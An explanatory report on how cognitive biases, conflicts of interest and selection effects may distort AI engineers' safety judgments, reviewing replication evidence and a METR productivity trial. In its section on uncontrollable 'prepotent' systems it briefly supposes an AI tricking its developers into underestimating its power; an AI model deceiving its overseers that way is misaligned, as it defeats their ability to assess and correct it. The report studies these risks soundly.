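# Cognitive biases and conflicts of interest among AI engineers as a risk to safe design

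## What are cognitive biases and conflicts of interest, and where can they enter the building of an AI system?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely largely on their own staff to judge whether those systems are safe. In this report, *AI engineer* means anyone who designs, trains, tests or approves an AI system, including researchers and technical managers. Like members of other professions, AI engineers can misjudge their own work in predictable ways, which psychologists study as cognitive biases. Some also stand to gain or lose money, career prospects or reputation depending on what they conclude, which ethicists and regulators study as a conflict of interest. In AI, "bias" also commonly means unfair outputs, such as those of a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men, but this report uses the word only for errors in the engineers' own judgment.

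### Cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment that pushes many people in the same direction. In a Next Big Idea Club summary of their book *Noise*, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use two teams of shooters to distinguish bias from random error. One team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, which is a shared error, or bias. The other team's shots scatter all over the target, which they call noise. Software teams produce plenty of noise. In a blog post on the same research, Collins reports that programmers who estimated the same project more than once gave figures that differed by a median of 71 percent.

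The difference matters when a company adds reviewers. Suppose *n* engineers independently estimate how risky a model is, and each estimate contains the same error *b* plus random scatter with variance *s*². The expected squared error of their average is then *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Adding reviewers shrinks *s*²/*n* towards zero but does not change *b*².

Ignorance is different from bias and easier to correct. An engineer who has never heard of a certain kind of attack will not test for it, but a colleague can fix that by describing the attack. By contrast, the cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang note in their research review, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), that people are not protected from anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first number they see, merely by knowing about it.

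Researchers have named more than 200 cognitive biases, and a few recur in ordinary engineering. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) collects examples from software work. *Confirmation bias* means seeking, noticing or trusting evidence that fits what one already believes. Programmers show it when they write tests to confirm that their code works instead of tests that might break it. *Anchoring* means staying too close to the first number, design or framing one meets. Mohanani and colleagues imagine a team in two offices that must estimate a job of about a week. The whiteboard in one office has a question about what the team can finish in two weeks, and the whiteboard in the other says only "two days". The people who see "two days" will tend to give the lower estimate. *Optimism bias* means expecting better outcomes for oneself or one's own project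 than the evidence supports, and it helps explain why projects of all kinds overrun their schedules and budgets.

*Escalation of commitment* means continuing a failing course because of what one has already put into it, as when a team that has spent a year on a database design keeps patching it even though starting over would take less work. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output with too little checking, as when a programmer adopts code from an AI assistant after reading only the assistant's summary of it. *Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. An engineer who hopes to ship a product on Friday may glance at a test it passed, then spend an afternoon looking for faults in a test it failed. Confirmation bias doesn't require such a wish. An engineer convinced that a model is dangerous may collect only the alarming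 outputs, yet still be glad to be wrong.

*Debiasing* is any training or procedure that aims to reduce a cognitive bias. Planning Poker, an estimating method that many software teams use, keeps developers from anchoring on the first estimate. Mohanani and colleagues point out that the method does not address optimism bias.

### Conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee defined it in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose the professional serves, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. For an AI engineer evaluating a system, it is judging accurately whether the system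 is safe. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues, and most are legitimate. Rules tend to focus on money because outsiders can measure it, and the committee did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

By this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the interest sways anybody. An engineer who holds shares in the company whose model is being tested has a conflict of interest even if all their judgments are sound. So does a safety researcher whose next grant depends on AI looking dangerous. An *independent evaluator*, meaning an outside body that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims, also has one if the developer pays for the evaluation and can choose someone else next time.

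The committee gave several reasons not to rely on reviewing someone's actual decisions, as people often suggest when told they have a conflict of interest. Professional work consists of many small judgments that nobody has time to review, and a review would probably not reveal the person's motive. An inquiry thorough enough to look for it would invade people's privacy. The people a decision affects can seldom check it themselves, and experts who can check it may do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons for several choices.

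The committee also distinguished conflicts of interest from dilemmas between two duties. Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw that many models share. Publishing it would let other developers repair their systems, but withholding it would keep it from criminals. The choice is hard, but it is not a conflict of interest because neither option serves a secondary interest.

### Three routes from an interest to a bad decision

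A conflict of interest can spoil a technical decision through deliberate misconduct, motivated reasoning, or selection. In deliberate misconduct, the plainest of the three, the engineer knows the purpose of what they are building. In 2017, a US judge sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, Liang had taken part in a nearly ten-year scheme to equip hundreds of thousands of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

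People can engage in motivated reasoning without realizing it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's contrast between asking "Can I believe it?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one. They suggest that people fail to notice the switch between these questions because self-interest acts quickly and automatically, while a sense of professional duty takes slow, deliberate thought, for which busy people have less capacity.

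Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, applied these ideas to financial auditors, who are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. They consider unconscious bias far more common than intentional corruption, and they base this view on psychological research, not on a count of audit failures. They also describe how a small concession might grow. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. In the second, the auditor needs to justify that decision and overlooks a practice that slightly breaks the rules. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier errors, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide the record.

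Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. If they are right, escalation of commitment can lead an honest professional from motivated reasoning to fraud. Their account also affects what evidence investigators should expect. At hearings in 2000, US securities regulators looked for an email or memo that would prove auditors' corrupt intent, but auditors who had deceived themselves would never have written one.

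Selection is harder to see because nobody's belief changes. A *selection effect* is a pattern that arises from who joins, stays or answers. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a deadly case in cardiology. In the late 1970s, heart specialists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could endanger some patients, and the research team around Harvard judged drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful and judged the drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks to establish instead of years.

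Drug companies sought out the hopeful researchers. When Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect, the companies cancelled the contracts. Researchers who kept their favourable views kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. In 1989, a large randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before working with industry as after.

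To rule out unconscious influence on researchers, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot directly change anyone's beliefs. Twenty simulated researchers compare withholding a drug, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, with giving it, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. They share evidence and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Their methods differ, so researcher *i* observes the drug succeeding at a rate *p*ᵢ that may be above or below the true 0.45. A company funds anyone whose *p*ᵢ exceeds the true rate by more than 0.03, and the funding pays for more trials. Newcomers copy their methods from existing researchers, most often from the most productive. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, withholding the drug. When all the researchers used the same method, the company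 had nobody to favour and the effect disappeared.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company could know such success rates in advance. In their simulation, the company has to learn the rates round by round, and it still shifts the consensus. Both studies are simulations, so they show that selection can mislead an honest community, but not how often it does. An AI company could create this kind of selection by hiring people who already consider its methods safe enough, while people who are worried turn down the job or resign. An institute that exists to warn about AI could select for the opposite view in the same way.

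### Where AI engineers must use discretion

People building a large AI model must make many decisions that neither the facts nor any rule settles. Five of these decisions directly affect safety.

First, someone lists the harms to look for, which might include help with weapons, break-ins to computer networks, deception of users and bad medical advice. Davies and Roy-Stang argue that developers may set narrow goals around the harms that come easily to mind and miss others worth preventing. They infer this from general psychology, not from observing AI teams. Still, an omission at this stage is hard to detect later, because no one tests for a harm that isn't on the list, so no test result reveals it.

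Engineers then decide which behaviour to reward in training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people or automatic graders score its answers, then train it further to give high-scoring answers more often. Someone has to write the grading instructions and decide, for example, whether an honest "I don't know" should score above a confident guess. The score is a quick stand-in for what the engineers care about, much as a steady heartbeat was for survival.

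Testers also choose how much effort to put into a *safety evaluation*, a test of whether a model can or will do something harmful. A model may fail at a dangerous task that it could do with better instructions, software tools or more attempts. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then *k* attempts will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For an ability that appears once in a hundred tries, ten attempts miss it about 90 percent of the time, and 300 attempts miss it about 5 percent of the time. Whether a tester stops at ten can depend on whether they would welcome a clean result or expect to find danger. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that developers racing a competitor may overrate their control over a system and so test it too little.

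Test results are often unclear. Some companies have set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. A model may score just under a threshold, or pass one version of a test and fail another, and an engineer must then decide whether the result reflects the model or a flaw in the test. Moore and colleagues report that auditors who have taken in information from a client's point of view later interpret ambiguous data in the client's favour. Evaluators can also err in the other direction. Davies and Roy-Stang warn that they may mistake chance patterns in a system's behaviour for real trends.

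The last step is the *release decision*, whether to put a model into use inside or outside the company. Managers weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and the drawbacks of delay, and they often approve a proposal that someone else wrote. This may weaken scrutiny. In experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, people were more willing to endorse another person's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Davies and Roy-Stang warn that errors of judgment about AI safety could have catastrophic consequences. They doubt that people will stop their own projects even when outsiders find them obviously unsafe, so they want AI companies to set up early-warning and monitoring systems.

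Discretion of this kind exists in every profession, but it matters more where no agreed test can settle the question. Diesel cars had to meet an official emissions test. An engineer whose car fails such a test has little room for self-deception and must fix the engine or cheat. No comparable test covers the safety of a large AI model as a whole, so an engineer who wants to release one can often find a reasonable-looking argument for doing so. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoning requires nothing more. The lack of a test also leaves researchers free to use different methods, which selection requires in Holman and Bruner's model. Without a test, observers can see when safety judgments differ, but not when they all err in the same direction.

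Ordinary quality checks may not fill the gap. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of clinical research in which industry-sponsored studies favoured their sponsors more often than independent studies did, although their measured quality was at least as good. They list choices that such checks can miss, such as giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or measuring a poor substitute for the outcome that matters. Agreement on a test is not enough by itself either. By the mid-1980s, cardiologists with and without industry money largely judged heart drugs by whether they stopped irregular beats, until a trial that counted deaths showed that this was the wrong measure.

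## Why do some researchers think these biases are especially dangerous in AI?

Several writers on AI risk believe that biases which ordinary engineering can tolerate might be disastrous in AI, because nobody may be able to correct a mistake in a powerful enough system. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a chapter about global catastrophes ranging from asteroid strikes to engineered viruses. He wrote that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, "it will probably be by mistake".

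Psychologists had documented many mistakes people make about risk, and Yudkowsky collected those that seemed to matter most. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. They also respond weakly to scale. When researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People's general feeling about a technology also affects how risky they think it is. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, people who learned that a technology had smaller benefits judged it riskier, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. Yudkowsky admits to something similar, having at first expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and not worried about it at all.

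### Two ways to misjudge a powerful system

In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a passage for a research agenda on AI and human survival, applying this kind of psychology to the people who build AI. A prospective co-author wanted it removed, fearing that AI researchers knew too little cognitive science, and Critch published it some years later. The passage is about AI systems that Critch calls *prepotent*. Once in use, they would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and people could not stop them even by acting together. A team could release such a system by mistake in two ways.

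In the first case, the developers do not realize that the system is beyond control. If no mature science exists for recognizing such a system, they have to interpret their test results by intuition, and two biases could mislead them. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the *illusion of control* as expecting personal success to be more likely than the objective odds warrant. This bias would lead the developers to overrate their ability to steer or stop the system. *Scope insensitivity* (or scope neglect), the weak response to scale that the bird study measured, would lead them to respond similarly to a system that might harm thousands of people and one that might harm billions.

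So the team releases the system. Critch adds that developers who misunderstood its power have probably misunderstood its aims too, which makes it likely to be *misaligned*, or at odds with human survival and flourishing. This inference is plausible but not certain, since a team could underrate a system's power and still have trained it well. Critch also considers a system that tricks its developers into underestimating its power, which would require a model of its own development and some social skill.

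In the second failure, the developers know or suspect that the system is prepotent but wrongly conclude that it is aligned. Critch assigns three more biases to this case:

- Escalation of commitment could keep a team working on a powerful design that has proved hard to align, when it should switch to a safer one.
- The *mere-exposure effect* is people's tendency to like things more as they encounter them more often. Developers who have spent months with a system might come to feel that it is safe.
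- Optimism bias could apply because a misaligned prepotent system would kill its developers too, which makes its release a personal risk. They might consider their system safer than a rival's, or expect it to harm other people but not themselves.

The illusion of control and scope insensitivity could mislead them here as well.

Critch knew that many experiments on bias had failed when other researchers repeated them, and tried to pick effects that had held up. For the illusion of control, Critch cites a 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 53 experiments. A 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments on the mere-exposure effect called the effect "robust and reliable". Critch cites two more meta-analyses for optimism bias. For escalation of commitment, Critch cites literature reviews and a study of software teams, and for scope insensitivity, separate studies of how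 people value public goods.

### Interests, and inventors who harmed themselves

The developers Critch describes gain nothing from their errors. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) adds a concern about conflicts of interest, arguing that people whose careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe and may need regulation. Yampolskiy compares them with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies, which denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better".

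A company that knows its claims are false is deceiving people deliberately, whereas AI engineers may only be engaged in motivated reasoning. Yampolskiy attributes doubt about AI risk partly to vested interests, but also to unfamiliarity with the literature and exposure to only the weaker arguments.

Davies and Roy-Stang extend the argument to about twenty biases, and to policymakers and the public as well as developers. They started from published lists of biases, selected those that might matter to AI safety, and dropped any with unconvincing evidence or no meaningful AI example. They reviewed literature and proposed experiments but ran none. Their method is a reasonable way to identify what could go wrong, but a long list of biases chosen for relevance is not evidence of how often any of them does harm.

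One objection to all these versions is that engineers want to live, so they would stop if their work might kill them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer it in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point to Max Valier, a rocket pioneer killed when his experimental engine exploded in 1930, and to Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during decades of alchemy. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work others used to dispute the link between cigarettes and lung cancer, died of colon cancer.

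One such case is enough to disprove the claim that self-preservation always keeps clever people safe, but the four cases cannot show how often it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares picked them for how they ended and left out inventors who got scared and added a safety valve. Some of the cases are also stronger evidence than others. It is unclear from the explosion of his engine whether Valier misjudged the danger or accepted it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only a decent chance that smoking caused Fisher's colon cancer, since long-term smokers get the disease 39 percent more often than non-smokers. On that figure, smoking would account for about 28 percent of colon cancers among such smokers (0.39/1.39), so it probably did not cause Fisher's.

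Yudkowsky and Soares's example of anaesthesia is more informative because it covers a whole profession and includes death rates. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 uses of anaesthesia ended in death, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate by a factor of 100. Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, suspect that anaesthetists had grown used to the earlier rate, which looked excellent by health care standards.

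Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI differs from these cases because some company leaders openly say that it is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Bridge engineers generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider calmly accepting the larger risk a radical case of scope neglect. If so, the bias affects how people respond to a risk, not how large they think it is. But an executive might also accept the risk deliberately, believing that a competitor would otherwise build the same system. That could be a terrible decision without resulting from a cognitive bias, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such explanations may contain some truth.

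### The argument as premises and a conclusion

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it needs something like five premises:

1. People make systematic errors of the kinds described above.
2. Expertise and high stakes do not remove these errors.
3. The errors occur when engineers build and judge AI systems.
4. On balance, they lead engineers to underestimate danger.
5. No check reliably catches them before they do irreversible harm.

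The conclusion is that well-meaning engineers may release a disastrous system that they sincerely consider safe.

If the five premises are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent. Yudkowsky warns in his chapter that people overestimate such combined probabilities and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. Correcting for the second error strengthens the argument, because one strong bias would be enough to satisfy the first three premises.

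If all five premises are true, they give people a reason to put less trust in an engineer's assurance that a system is safe, but they do not prove that any particular system is dangerous. Yudkowsky advises anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to first refute the opponent's factual errors, and asks why the psychology would matter if there are none.

### Have the cited effects held up?

Of Critch's five biases, the illusion of control has the most questionable experimental evidence. In Langer's best-known experiment, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had received one at random. In *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman recounts that Kühberger and colleagues tried to reproduce such findings in four experiments in 1995 and failed each time. They suspected that the published successes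 might be exceptions among many unreported failures. If so, a meta-analysis of published experiments would overstate the effect.

After Critch wrote the passage, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) reported a much larger test in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, with 17 preregistered experiments and 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people with randomly assigned numbers. Across the experiments, choice rarely made any difference. Where it seemed to, some participants already believed that certain tickets were luckier, and those who could choose picked them.

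These results are evidence against choice as a cause of the illusion, but not against every cause. Langer and Roth found in 1975 that early wins in a game of pure chance made people overrate their ability to predict the outcome. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication that succeeded with a smaller effect than expected and one with mixed results. A developer whose first safety tests go well is arguably more like Langer and Roth's early winners than like someone holding a lottery ticket. Gelman still thinks that people overrate their control all the time, and wants experiments to explain this, not just remind people of it.

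The classic study of escalation of commitment has also been hard to replicate. In 1976, Staw reported that people put more money into a failing project when they were personally responsible for it. Białek and colleagues, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no sign of this among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two experiments on a related effect, in which people were more likely to persist with a task after they or a partner had put effort into it. Past effort may therefore keep teams attached to a design, even if personal responsibility matters less than Staw thought.

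Optimism bias has replicated better. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me* reports that Chan and Feldman replicated a 1984 study in which people rated their own risks as lower than other people's, though with a weaker effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The replication listed in FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking* did not support the related idea that high stakes alone change how likely people think something is. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that developers misjudge the odds of extinction merely because the stakes are high.

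The other two biases are harder to apply to AI because of what the experiments measured. Studies of mere exposure measure liking, so Critch has to assume that people who like a system will also think it safe, an assumption that Finucane's results give some support. Scope insensitivity has appeared in studies of birds, lakes, wilderness areas and human lives. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, the stated risk from drinking water rose 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. But these studies asked people what they would pay, rather than asking them to predict how a machine would behave.

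### From the laboratory to an AI company

Yudkowsky defends the second premise with studies of experts. In one, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range that they thought had a 50 percent chance of including the answer. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers' errors had been independent and their confidence justified, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they all judged the same embankment, so one surprising property of the clay could have misled all of them.

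Yudkowsky cites a study in China in which stakes equivalent to three months' salary did not eliminate bias. Money can still reduce it. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment on the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a detailed description as more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. A small incentive cut the error rate from 58 to 33 percent. Experience may also change a bias without removing it. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that a manager's earlier mistake affected later persistence with failing projects. The effect depended on whether the mistake had been to continue a failing project or to abandon a promising one.

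The third premise has the least direct support. In 2008, Yudkowsky acknowledged that psychologists had not yet run experiments on how people think about existential risks. In 2025, Davies and Roy-Stang were still proposing basic ones. In one, participants would play an online game with an AI partner that follows their instructions 100, 90 or 80 percent of the time, then rate their control over it from 0 to 10. Ratings well above the true level would be evidence of an illusion of control. Davies and Roy-Stang also claim that competition makes this illusion worse, but they base this on research into financial trading.

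Yampolskiy reports that after a paper described how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors to express concern about its effect on AI research funding. This anecdote suggests that some researchers have an interest in protecting funding, but not that the interest changed anybody's technical judgment. Measurements from studies of engineers in other fields are stronger evidence, though they have to be extrapolated to AI.

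Psychology alone does not settle the fourth premise. Critch accepts that scope insensitivity could make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, but focuses on underestimation because AI researchers are well funded and generally optimistic. Davies and Roy-Stang note that optimism and pessimism can coexist, and several of the biases they discuss could also inflate fears of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares instead point to a selection effect. As they remember it, the people who took the danger most seriously in 2015 did not found AI companies. Yet Sam Altman, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that many people who said such things did not deeply believe them, but this would be hard to test.

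Ordinary checks catch some of these errors. In the conjunction experiment, the error rate fell to about 17 percent when participants could consult two other people. Consultation helps less when everyone shares the same error. Researchers in a mature science can also miss errors. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, and the bomb yielded fifteen.

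The physicists could correct their equations afterwards, and anaesthetists could learn from thousands of operations. By Critch's definition, nobody could stop a prepotent system after its release, so engineers would have to learn enough from weaker systems first. People who expect many smaller, survivable failures first can regard bias as a familiar engineering problem, but those who expect few warnings, or expect engineers to explain them away, have much more reason to fear it.

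## Do trained engineers show these biases in their own work?

Few researchers have measured cognitive biases among people who build AI systems. Many more have studied these biases among software developers, who also write code, test it and decide when it is good enough to release. Mohanani and colleagues reviewed this research and found 65 papers from 1990 to 2016, covering 37 biases. Anchoring came up in 26 papers, confirmation bias in 23 and overconfidence in 16. These counts reflect which biases researchers chose to study, so they don't measure how often developers make each error.

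Eighteen of the papers analysed no data of their own, and most of the others reported experiments, usually in a laboratory. Researchers had suggested remedies for only six of the 37 biases, and none of the papers had strong evidence that a remedy worked. *Debiasing through Reconception*, a research plan by Hietala and Turhan (2025), still listed the lack of field studies as a gap.

### Estimates and tests

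*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) describes an experiment in which professional developers made estimates after seeing a high or low anchor. Some had attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on bias. The anchors had a very strong effect, which the workshop weakened, mainly for the high anchor, but did not eliminate. The workshop also made the estimates about three times less variable. The experimenters did not know how long the benefit would last.

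The wording of a question can also shift an estimate. Mohanani and colleagues describe a study in which developers were less optimistic when asked how much effort a given task required than when asked how much they could finish in a given number of hours.

One study in the review observed developers writing tests to confirm that their code works, a habit that is more relevant to safety. Suppose a program should accept ages from 0 to 120. A developer with this habit might enter 35 and 60 but never try −5 or 400, which are more likely to expose a fault. Other studies in the review associate confirmation bias with more defects, including some that surface after release.

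Expertise did not reliably protect people from these biases. Programming skill seemed to make no difference to how much people preferred confirming tests, although people trained in logical reasoning showed less confirmation bias. Experienced developers and testers who no longer developed or tested software also showed less of it than those who still did. One study suggested that experts anchor less than novices. But in another, people in technical roles gave more optimistic estimates for web projects than people in non-technical roles, despite presumably knowing more about the work.

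### Ten developers on an ordinary day

An error in a laboratory exercise might not matter much at work, where developers can run their code and see it fail. Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale from the Trenches*, watched ten developers at a US software start-up for up to an hour each as they did their usual work and thought aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a program. They then looked for signs of bias in each action and noted whether the developer later had to undo, redo or discard it.

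They labelled 953 actions, about 46 percent, as biased. Developers reversed 80 percent of these, compared with 31 percent of the other actions. The most common problem was fixation, in which a developer held on to an early assumption despite evidence against it. One developer was convinced that a database query had the wrong syntax and tried five variations. None could have succeeded, because the programming environment had stopped working. After restarting it, the developer had to try all five again.

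The 46 percent figure depends on a very broad definition of bias, which includes taking the most convenient route and leaving unused template code in a file. These are sometimes sensible ways to save time. The researchers also judged bias and reversal from the same recordings, so an action may have looked more biased once they knew it had failed. Their statistical test treated the actions as independent, but one developer's fixation on a single wrong hypothesis produced 91 reversals. The study is good evidence that working developers get stuck on wrong ideas, but much weaker evidence of how often. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, 48.8 percent, for people programming with AI assistants.

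These mistakes wasted the start-up's time. The developers usually discovered them within minutes because the code failed. People judging a whole project may not get that kind of feedback for years.

### Projects that continue too long

In 1992, California began building a computer system to handle child support payments, under a contract worth $75.5 million. The project soon ran into cost overruns and political disputes, but the state did not cancel it until 1997, after spending $100 million directly. For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed auditors who monitor computer projects to find out whether such cases were rare. They chose auditors because they expected managers to be reluctant to discuss their own failures. Of the 2,231 auditors they contacted, 579 replied.

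Keil and colleagues asked experienced auditors what percentage of projects had escalated, meaning that a troubled project kept receiving resources when the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. The average answers were 38 percent for the auditors' last five projects, 30 percent for all the projects in their careers, and 38 percent for computer projects in general. Escalation lasted 21 months on average. Auditors might overstate the frequency if companies assign them to troubled projects, or understate it if companies that employ auditors manage their projects unusually well.

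The survey also compared 243 escalated projects with 91 others. Auditors rated 23 percent of the escalated projects as completed and successful, compared with 84 percent of the others. Among projects that exceeded their budgets, the average overrun was 156 percent for escalated projects and 18 percent for the others. These differences probably exaggerate the harm escalation causes, because Keil and colleagues asked the comparison group to choose a completed project that had gone smoothly.

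Their attempt to explain escalation is more informative. They asked whether the manager had argued that the team had come too far to quit, or was too close to the end to stop. After adjusting for project size, the odds that a project had escalated were about 21 times higher when the manager showed both attitudes than when the manager showed neither. It is easy to believe a software project is nearly finished, because programmers' estimates of progress often climb steadily to 90 percent and then barely move. Some projects remain "90 percent complete" for half their duration.

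Signs that a manager needed to justify an earlier decision to themselves did not predict escalation. This fits with later researchers' difficulty replicating Staw's experiment on personal responsibility. But an auditor can hardly tell what a manager is thinking, and Keil and colleagues warn against reading much into the result.

Concealment did predict escalation, with odds about seven times higher when managers had hidden bad news from their superiors, distorted it and put a positive spin on it. Some of these managers may have known that the project was failing and feared for their careers. In that case, the cause was a conflict of interest, not a cognitive bias, and teaching them about sunk costs would not have helped. Auditors who remembered a failed project may also have assumed the worst about the person who ran it.

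### A trial that compared belief with measurement

A trial of AI programming tools allowed a more direct comparison than an auditor's opinion that a manager should have stopped, because the researchers could compare developers' beliefs about their own work with the time it took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large, publicly available software projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

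Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done either with AI allowed or without generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, and reported how long they had spent on each.

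The researchers defined the effect of AI as

*S* = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted their estimate for the difficulty of the tasks, using the developers' own forecasts. Before starting, the developers predicted a value of −24 percent. After finishing, they believed it had been −20 percent. The measured value was +19 percent. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, they would have expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed that they had needed 80, and actually needed about 119.

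The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds.

The developers may have misjudged their speed for several reasons, which the trial could not separate. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they could not compare the two directly. Some found that work with AI took less effort, and may have mistaken ease for speed. Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for answers, checking them and sitting idle. Their final estimate was also close to their first, possibly because of anchoring.

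Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict the result. The 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, expected AI to shorten the tasks by 38 percent, and the 34 economics experts expected 39 percent. The researchers offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. This is one of the few measurements that include people who build AI, and their forecasts were badly wrong. But the economists were equally wrong, so the result does not suggest that working on AI makes people especially optimistic about it. Both groups had reasons for their optimism, since earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found speedups of 21 and 56 percent.

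The sample of sixteen developers is small, and METR's confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. But even a 2 percent slowdown would contradict the developers' belief that they had saved 20 percent of their time. The developers reported their own hours, though other ways of measuring time gave similar results. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same slowdown in other settings. Their developers knew their very large, mature projects very well, so an AI tool had less to add than it would in a new project or unfamiliar code.

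### Newer tools and the same difficulty

METR's estimates from a second experiment no longer show a slowdown. The experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18 percent for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

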